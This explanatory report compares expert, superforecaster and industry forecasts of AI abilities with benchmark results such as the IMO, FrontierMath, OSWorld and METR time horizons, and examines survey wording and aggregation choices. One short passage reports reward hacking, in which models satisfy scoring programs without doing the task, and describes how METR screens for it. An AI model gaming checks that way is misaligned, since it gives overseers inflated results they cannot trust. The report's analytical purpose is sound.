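# Comparing Frontier AI Models with Expert Forecasts of Their Abilities

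## What is being compared, and who made the forecasts

In July 2025 experimental AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the foremost mathematics contest for school students. In 2022 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments (mostly on geopolitics), had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%. Domain experts, whose claim rests on knowledge of the subject, had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

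Since 2021, researchers, tournament entrants and company heads have put numbers and dates on what frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) would be able to do, and many of those dates have now passed. Did the models do better than informed people expected, and how can we tell? In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want governments to base safety measures on what AI systems can do. If abilities arrive earlier than forecast, planners who rely on the forecasts will have those measures ready too late.

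This report compares AI models with forecasts of their abilities, but public predictions about AI are often about its spread or its effects. Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into products and when it measurably affects the economy or security. In their example, a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is evidence about the researcher's prediction but very little evidence about the economist's.

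### Forecast, result and rule

A comparison needs a dated forecast, a measured result and a rule for judging the gap between them. The Olympiad case has the first two, but the headline figures for both need careful interpretation.

What forecasters could have known depends on when they made their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By early July 2025, the same question had become much easier. The research group Epoch AI noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that no AI system had yet reached a gold-level score. Google's system had earned a silver the year before, however, so a forecast of 2.3% would have been far worse then than it was in 2022.

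Both systems solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded. That was enough for gold but not enough to beat the best students, which Popular Science emphasized in its headline, *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. If the 2022 question had asked about first place, the same score would have led to the opposite answer.

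Someone who gives a probability of 2.3% to each of fifty unlikely events should expect about one of them to happen, so the gold medals alone don't show that the superforecasters made a mistake. They do show that the domain experts put nearly four times as much probability on what happened as the superforecasters did. Judging the forecasts further requires many settled questions and a formula, fixed in advance, for how much to penalize each miss.

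### A score, a date or a probability

Most forecasts of AI abilities take one of three forms: a score at a given date, a date for a given milestone, or the probability of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute used all three in one survey in April and May 2026, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Two of the questions were about the 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully 80% of the time.

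- A score at a date: how long will the best 80% time horizon be by the end of 2026? The median expert answered 3.4 hours.
- A date for a milestone: when will that horizon reach eight hours? The median expert gave even odds of 2030 or earlier.
- A probability of an event: will most of the panel agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists? The median expert put this at 80%.

The second answer is a median of medians. Each panelist gave their own median, the year they thought as likely to be too early as too late, and the institute then took the median of those years.

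Forecasts of scores, dates and probabilities can be wrong in different ways. A score forecast can be too high or too low, and the size of the error is clear once the forecast date arrives. A date forecast is wrong as soon as the milestone arrives early, but if the milestone is late, nobody can tell until the forecast date has passed. As of this review in 2026, the only milestones expected around 2030 that have already happened are those that came early, so a tally of reached milestones will lean towards "faster than expected" even if the forecasters had no bias. The remedy is to also count the milestones that forecasters expected by now but that have not happened. As the Olympiad shows, a single probability has to be judged together with other forecasts before it can count for or against a forecaster.

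Underneath, the forms are closely related. Write S(t) for the state of the art at date t, meaning the best score that any system has reached on a benchmark by then, and T(s) for the first date on which some system reaches the score s. A record cannot fall, so S(t) is at least s exactly when T(s) is no later than t, and therefore

P(S(t) ≥ s) = P(T(s) ≤ t).

Someone with a full set of beliefs about dates therefore also has beliefs about scores, each of them a probability. The Olympiad figures came from beliefs about dates. Participants forecast the year of the first AI gold medal, and the institute reported the probability they had given to what happened.

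The conversion requires more judgement when people give only a few points of their distribution. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a recurring poll of AI researchers, respondents gave three pairs of year and probability for each milestone. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that an analyst must then use judgement to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and to merge the curves into one. A published forecast such as "50% by 2028" therefore depends on the analyst's choice of curve as well as the respondents' opinions.

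### The forecasters

"Informed people" is a loose phrase, and the projects that gathered forecasts have filled it very differently.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers who had published in top-tier AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them answered, up from 738 in the 2022 round. Among other forecasts, they gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing site or fine-tune a language model by 2028. Over a thousand researchers answered a further round in December 2024. These people know the technical obstacles first-hand, and the surveys are valuable because machine-learning researchers rarely put predictions on record otherwise, as the blog Planned Obsolescence observed in 2023. But they weren't chosen for their skill at forecasting, which is separate from technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues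 add that no expert can yet have a track record on AGI itself.

Superforecasters, unlike subject experts, qualify by their past accuracy, whatever the subject. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, summarizes research showing that superforecasters are rare, that they beat even the pooled forecast of a crowd, and that subject experts often forecast poorly in their own field. It also says that forecasting skill does not necessarily carry over from one domain to another. AI tests whether it does, because superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitics, where the status quo is often a good guess.

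The 2022 tournament gave the same questions to 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in various fields that bear on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". They still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. Sarma and colleagues take this as a hint that forecasting skill over short horizons may not extend to transformative events. That may be so, but an outsider can't tell from the disagreement alone which side to trust.

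A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys a wider range of people. The same institute has sent out its surveys monthly since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. More than a third of the experts work on policy, but profession seems to make little difference to the forecasts. When the institute compared the professions two at a time on each question, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. The experts differed more from the public, who predicted less progress than the experts did in 71% of cases.

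Other forecasters selected themselves. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, invited readers to forecast the following year, mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI's analysis, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counted 421 respondents. Some had serious credentials, such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but most were junior. Of all respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years of it or less. Half expected machines that outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The respondents follow AI closely and expect a great deal from it, so their median shouldn't be taken as the view of the field.

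A scenario combines many forecasts that depend on one another. *AI 2027*, a narrative that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a single course of events in which AI systems automate AI research and capabilities then surge. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario gave its authors' modal forecast, the single most likely path, and that their median forecast was later. A milestone can slip by decades but can't arrive before today, so the long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode. Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* may therefore match what its authors expected overall.

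Company leaders have also made forecasts. They see models before release, which no outside panel does, but they have products to sell and money to raise. Their forecasts are seldom specific enough to score. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, but gave no test for deciding whether that had happened. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. Elon Musk of xAI did give a number, a probability of about 100% that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes all three alongside its panel's median forecasts, which are for much slower progress.

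### The benchmarks that recur

Forecasters have repeatedly used a small number of benchmarks, partly because a public score makes a question easy to settle. Most of these benchmarks cover mathematics or computing. The newest is LiveCodeBench Pro, for which Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) recruited Olympiad medalists to label the problems.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Described by |
|---|---|---|
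| MATH | Answer free-response questions from contests for the best US high-school students | Planned Obsolescence |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions across many academic and professional subjects | Planned Obsolescence |
| FrontierMath | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real faults and requests from public Python software projects | Epoch AI |
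| OSWorld | Carry out 361 simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document | Epoch AI |
| Cybench | Find and exploit weaknesses in programs, in tasks from professional security contests | Epoch AI |
| RE-Bench | Improve on starting code in seven open-ended machine-learning problems | Epoch AI |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Solve programming-contest problems, with new ones added as contests take place | Zheng and colleagues |

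The same score can mean different things on different benchmarks. Blind guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so the 44% that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored when the benchmark appeared in 2020 was less impressive than it looks. Guessing scores almost nothing on MATH, where the best model began at about 7% in January 2021 and the computer science undergraduates who tried the problems scored between 40% and 90%. RE-Bench uses a scale rather than percentages. The starting code scores 0, the work of human experts scores 1, and a model can score above 1. Epoch AI worked out a theoretical ceiling of about 1.82 and found that some respondents to the AI Digest survey had forecast scores above it, apparently without considering that a ceiling existed.

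LiveCodeBench Pro sorts its problems by difficulty, using the same rating scale as competitive programmers. A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. Problems rated above 3,000 count as hard, and more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve them. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that the institute chose this tier for its panel in late 2025. When Zheng and colleagues published their first results in June 2025, every model they had tested scored zero on the hard problems, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

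## Turning a forecast into a claim that can be checked

A forecast usually starts as a vague belief, such as that AI will soon program as well as a professional. Before anyone can compare it with a model's performance, someone has to put it into words, ask for it in a particular form, combine it with other people's answers, and record who answered and when. These choices can move the published number by decades even if nobody's opinion changes.

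### What would count

To make a forecast of when AI will be able to do a day's freelance programming checkable, forecasters need to specify whether a system counts if only its developer can run it, or if it costs ten times a programmer's fee. They also need to specify who decides whether the work is good enough.

The first of these matters even for a result as clear as the Olympiad gold medals. Experimental systems won them, so they show what AI could do in July 2025 but not what the models on sale could do.

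The research group AI Impacts, which runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, defined feasibility loosely. Sandkühler and colleagues explain that a task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to, even if no lab tried. That suits a question about technical possibility, but it makes the forecast easier to confirm than to refute. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one by 2028 won't prove that it isn't, because every lab may have had other priorities.

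The Forecasting Research Institute was more exact in a LEAP question about the state of AI in 2030. According to the terms quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), an existing system must be able to do the task, typically at least as reliably as people who did it professionally in 2025. The computing must also cost no more than such a professional would earn in the same time. If a programmer earns $60 an hour, an eight-hour job allows $480 of computing, so a system that needs $5,000 doesn't count even if its code is good.

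According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute settles some questions with outside data and others with the panel's own later answers. Respondents see the rules for settling each question before they forecast, but the institute still had to drop a question about the use of AI in school lessons because too many people had misinterpreted it.

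Small changes in wording can change a forecast by decades. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, even though the answers should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

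Sandkühler and colleagues don't know why. Either of two other differences between the versions might have shifted the answers. Only people given the task version were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only those given the occupation version were first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Whatever the cause, a reader who sees only one of the dates will get a badly incomplete idea of what the researchers expected.

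### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also asked for forecasts in two forms. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing).

The two forms produce different dates, although they should agree. For machines that outdo people at every task, the half of respondents given fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years after 2023. The half given fixed years forecast the same chance by 2057, 34 years after 2023. If such machines arrive in 2048, they will be eight years later than the first forecast and nine years earlier than the second. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

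The raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulated, show that the gap doesn't come from the statistics. When the researchers had to say how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years. When others had to give the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only for a span of 40 years. (The last span for this milestone was 40 years rather than 50 because of an old mistake, which AI Impacts kept so that its surveys would stay comparable.)

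Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts. Sandkühler and colleagues therefore gave the two halves equal weight, which is reasonable, but the result is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers. If two surveys use different forms, a difference between their forecast dates may not reflect a difference in opinion.

The scale on which people answer also matters, especially for small probabilities. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. Sandkühler and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less easily swayed by the scale because of their training in numbers.

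### From many answers to one number

AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability. Two parameters usually aren't enough to match three points, so some curves don't match the respondent's answers well. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve was at 99.98% by then. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

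The next step is to combine the curves. Averaging the years is hopeless, because some people answer "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. For the automation of all occupations, the mean answer to the 50% question was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. AI Impacts instead averaged the probabilities at each date. If F₁(t) to Fₙ(t) are the probabilities that n respondents give to arrival by date t, the combined forecast is

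F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and the headline is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Adamczewski took the median of the n probabilities at each date instead, and also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving each question equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: tasks only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
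| Adamczewski: tasks and occupations merged, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can therefore give a headline year of 2047 or 2073. Most of the difference comes from merging the questions, since Adamczewski found that the mean and median methods give very similar median years when applied to each question separately. The choice between them matters more at the ends of the curve. A few people who are confident of early arrival can raise the mean probability for early dates but barely change the median, so the median curve starts lower and then climbs faster. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

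Merging the two dates prevents articles from reporting only one of them. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, which is much earlier, and one gave both. But merging seems to make the forecasts harder to check. If respondents took the two questions to mean different things, the merged date of 2073 is not a forecast for either question.

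Panels that collect ranges face a similar choice. For example, three people might forecast the top score on a benchmark at the end of next year. Each gives a ten-point range, is sure the score will fall within it, and thinks every score in it is equally likely.

| Forecaster | Range | Own median | Chance of a score above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20–30% | 25% | 0 |
| Ben | 40–50% | 45% | 0 |
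| Chloe | 80–90% | 85% | 100% |

The median of their medians is 45%. If we summarize their uncertainty the same way, with the median of their 25th percentiles and the median of their 75th, we get a range of 42.5% to 47.5%. This range matches Ben's, and it makes the group look united and certain.

A pooled distribution keeps all three opinions. It gives the chance of each score if we pick one of the three people at random and then draw a score from that person's range. Its median is also 45%, but its middle half runs from 27.5% to 82.5%. If the result is 84%, the group looks badly wrong when judged by the medians, even though the pooled distribution gave a one in three chance to a score in that high range.

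Murphy and colleagues publish both kinds of summary for LEAP. For the share of US work hours that people will do with help from generative AI in 2030, the medians of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while the middle half of the pool ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. The two ranges differ less than in the invented case because the real experts were individually unsure. Across all such questions, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variance, compared with almost 99% for Ana, Ben and Chloe. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

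Pooling describes a group's opinions well, but it doesn't necessarily produce the most accurate forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which forecasts were well calibrated, meaning their probabilities matched how often things happened, but were no longer so after being pooled.

### What the forecasters knew, and who they were

AI Impacts collected its answers between 5 and 24 October 2023, and the journal article appeared in October 2025. Dating the forecasts by the article would credit the respondents with two years of news they had not seen. Respondents to the same survey can also have different information if a model is released while it is open. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the AI Digest was still collecting forecasts for 2025, so only the later respondents could take it into account.

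Forecasters sometimes start from wrong information. In the LEAP question about work hours, the institute told respondents that the current figure was 2%, which came from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the original baseline but a little over four times the new one. Respondents who reasoned in multiples would presumably have answered higher if they had seen 4.1%. If the true figure for 2030 is 30%, part of the error will come from the baseline rather than from their view of AI.

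Like the company leaders, LEAP's panelists from leading AI companies could have seen unreleased results. That would make their forecasts more useful to a planner but harder to use as a test of foresight, because a prediction about next year's models may partly describe a model that already exists, and readers can't tell from the forecast's date whether the forecaster had seen it.

The respondents may not represent all the researchers who were invited. AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 15% of them answered, which is normal for so large a survey. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, it offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only vaguely in its invitations. This seems to have worked, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. But it also means that most of the forecasts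 came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

Not all 2,778 respondents answered every question. The forecast for all tasks is based on answers from 1,714 people, the one for all occupations on 774, and the one for any single task, such as building a payment site, on about 250. Answers also varied by background, with researchers who took their first degree in Asia expecting machines to surpass people at every task 11 years sooner than the others did.

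LEAP's organisers compared the experts who responded with the group they had set out to represent. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement about doing as much good as possible in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of respondents. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these and other differences barely changed the main results. That is reassuring, but weights can only correct for traits that somebody recorded. The lab employees who declined may have had more to hide or less time than those who responded, and giving more weight to their colleagues' answers doesn't show what they thought.

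The number of experts who completed a LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, so a change in the panel's median over time may come partly from a change in who answered.

### The LEAP scenario question

In its first survey, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional help. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The "moderate" scenario lies in between. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, the experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid.

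When Murphy and colleagues released their report on 10 November 2025, they presented the second figure as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and compared it with the company leaders' much bolder predictions. In a footnote, they described the answers as probabilities that panelists would choose a given scenario. The question asked about shares of a vote, so neither description fits it.

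Bouchard criticized the question on the Effective Altruism Forum within days, at first for a different reason. Even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, and respondents could not choose stagnation, so the options might have pushed them towards faster forecasts. Connacher Murphy, replying in a personal capacity, pointed out that respondents only had to pick the *best* match, which leaves room for slower or faster outcomes, and agreed that the report should have included that qualification. Murphy added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard still argued that the only way to find out whether the options biased the answers is to try a second version of the question with different options.

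On 20 November Bouchard raised the more serious problem, which is that a forecaster's answer contains no probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should someone who is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

A little algebra shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists the expert expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share who will choose it anyway if it doesn't. Then

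expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

An expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to recognize it if it happens (a) and 15% to see it if it doesn't (b). The expected share is then 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 21.5%, more than twice the expert's probability. The expected share and the probability are sure to match only if the whole panel will recognize rapid progress when it happens and nobody will see it when it hasn't. The expert should answer 21.5% only if the institute scores by squared error. If it scores by absolute error, the expert should answer 15%, the share in the much more likely case.

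Murphy defended the design by saying that it lets the institute reward accuracy. Nobody can look up in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count its panelists' votes. That is an advantage, though it doesn't make a vote share a probability. The institute changed the text after a second forum writer took up the argument with it. By 2 December the report said that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will find the rapid scenario the closest match.

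The new sentence matches the question, but the institute can't recover the experts' probabilities from their answers, and it can't be sure that everyone answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster has acknowledged misreading it. The report also contains another 23% that is easy to confuse with this one. It is the share of experts whose own median forecast has AI solving at least 90% of FrontierMath by 2030, so it isn't a probability either.

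The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey asked panelists for the timing of the rapid scenario. Its question about AGI also kept a panel as judge, but asked for the probability of a majority verdict, which can be checked by seeing whether a majority forms. Panelists' answers still depend on how generously they expect their fellow panelists to judge.

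## Measuring what a model can do

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, measured at most 18.7% in its own tests of o3. The difference affects how we judge forecasts for 2025. The AI Digest survey gave respondents OpenAI's figure as a starting point but settled the question with Epoch AI's measurement of the best model at the end of the year, 40.7%. The state of the art therefore rose by 22 points in 2025 if we count from Epoch AI's figure, but only about 16 if we count from OpenAI's. A forecaster who started from 25% and guessed the 22-point gain exactly would have answered 47% and looked too optimistic.

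Epoch AI notes that its scores are often somewhat lower than OpenAI's. This is unsurprising because developers know their own models well, can use more computing power on each problem, and choose which results to announce. Scores from an outside tester are easier to compare with one another, but they may understate what a model can do if the tester uses it poorly.

### Which model counts

The organisers of a question about the state of the art can only use scores that somebody has measured. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tests how well AI systems carry out technical tasks on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a running list of results that doesn't cover all of the most capable models. In mid-2026 it had no entry for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If such omissions affect the recorded state of the art, they can only lower it.

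The same thing probably happened with RE-Bench. The best score on record at the end of 2025 was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. The Gemini run also covered only five of the seven tasks, and a full run might have given a higher or lower score because the theoretical maximum differs between tasks, from 1.25 to 2.53. The maximum averages 1.82 over all seven tasks, but over five it could average anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing.

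Companies also have models that outsiders can't test. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusual access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If a forecasting question covers every existing system, the organisers may have to settle it without information about the best one.

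Even for public models, which one ranks best depends on the tester. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The testing company Artificial Analysis has its own index, on which Astra scored 61, level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1, according to *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A prediction that OpenAI would have the leading model that month was therefore right only on Epoch AI's index.

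### Prompts, tools and computing time

Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model's best performance. A language model only produces text, so the tester adds a scaffold (or harness), a program that lets the model run code or use a browser and shows it the results. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Afterwards, staff check whether the model had enough tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

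Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, sometimes by a lot. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the abstract puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, recorded a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the model's provider. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. The higher score better measures what the model can do with the right help, while the lower one is more useful for comparing it with other models in the same harness. A forecast that the record score would pass 90% in 2026 could be right or wrong depending on the harness, which few forecasters would have thought to specify.

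Scores also depend on the computing budget. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use benchmark, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. The seven-point gap understates the improvement because Astra took only about half as long. Comparisons also depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens or money. In Artificial Analysis' coding tests, Astra scored two points more than Sol with a third of the tokens, but it cost about the same because OpenAI charges more for each Astra token. A question with a spending limit, like LEAP's question about freelance software work, can only be answered with a score obtained within that limit.

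Repeated attempts can raise a score much further. According to Epoch AI, AI models had solved 57% of the FrontierMath problems at least once by October 2025, although the best single model scored only 40.7% at the end of the year. Pooling successes across all models and runs shows which problems AI models can solve, but no single available system solves them all.

### Leaked questions and faulty answers

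If a model's training data include the test questions, the model may recall answers instead of working them out. This is called contamination, and it makes models look better than they are. *MathArena* (2025) avoided it by testing over 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held in 2025, which were too new to have leaked into training data. It found substantial progress in mathematical ability, but also confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks.

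Another defence is to keep the questions secret. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and in a March research note METR (2026) tested how much the public ones affected its results. Excluding them changed the 50% time horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, although the drop looks like the result of a leak. Nearly all of the difference came from a few RE-Bench problems that involve optimizing code, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. METR suspects that the case mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a result.

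Developers can also raise a score legitimately by training on similar tasks. The critique *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, and that most of these were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. AI companies train heavily for both, whether or not they have METR's chart in mind. This isn't a problem for forecasting the score itself, but it is a problem when someone treats the score as evidence about office work or scientific research.

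Wrong answer keys lower a model's score by marking correct work as wrong. Separate analyses put the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10%, so a forecast of 97% could have come true only if models passed some faulty tests. Epoch AI doubts that errors explain why the best score stopped at 80.9% in 2025, because models had between them solved 87% of the problems.

Scoring programs can also score a model too highly. Some models satisfy the program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review, but any hack they miss makes the model look better.

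### Benchmarks that change or run out

OSWorld changed while the AI Digest forecasts were open. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and later rewrote 10% of the instructions. The test also relies on live web data for 10% of its tasks. Respondents had forecast progress from a score of 24.5% on the old tasks, but the final score came from the new ones. Nobody can tell whether the changes raised or lowered scores without running the same model on both sets. Epoch AI also raised the year-end result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but that is a different test, so the matching figures don't show that progress stopped.

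A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models. Astra scored 98% on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so even a model twice as capable could hardly score higher. Saturation therefore makes the best models look closer in ability than they are and makes progress appear to have slowed. It can also make cautious forecasts look more accurate than they were. Someone who predicted 95% on the FrontierMath tier would have missed Astra's score by only three points, even if Astra could solve problems much harder than any on the test.

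In a May 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham argued that designers of new benchmarks must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, easy grading, problems on which human experts still do better than models, and short tasks, which METR gave up.

### Deriving the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure. It puts models of very different ability on one scale, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly two hours for o3 in 2025.

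The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. A typical mid-length task, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes about nine minutes, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, t is two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

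Each model then attempted each task about eight times. METR counted every attempt as a pass or a fail, using a threshold based on human performance where the task had a continuous score. Models passed less often on longer tasks, and the relationship was close to a straight line when the researchers plotted success against the logarithm of task length. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

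p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the model's passes and fails as well as possible. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

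horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes when β is 1 but less than four minutes when β is 0.5, because success falls more gradually with a lower β. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest.

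Kwa and colleagues also plotted the horizons against release dates and found that the best 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't force the trend to be exponential.

### Error bars and version 1.1

METR calculates error bars by drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and fitting the curve again. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The range is wide for the best models because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would include both a forecast of six hours and a forecast of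 60.

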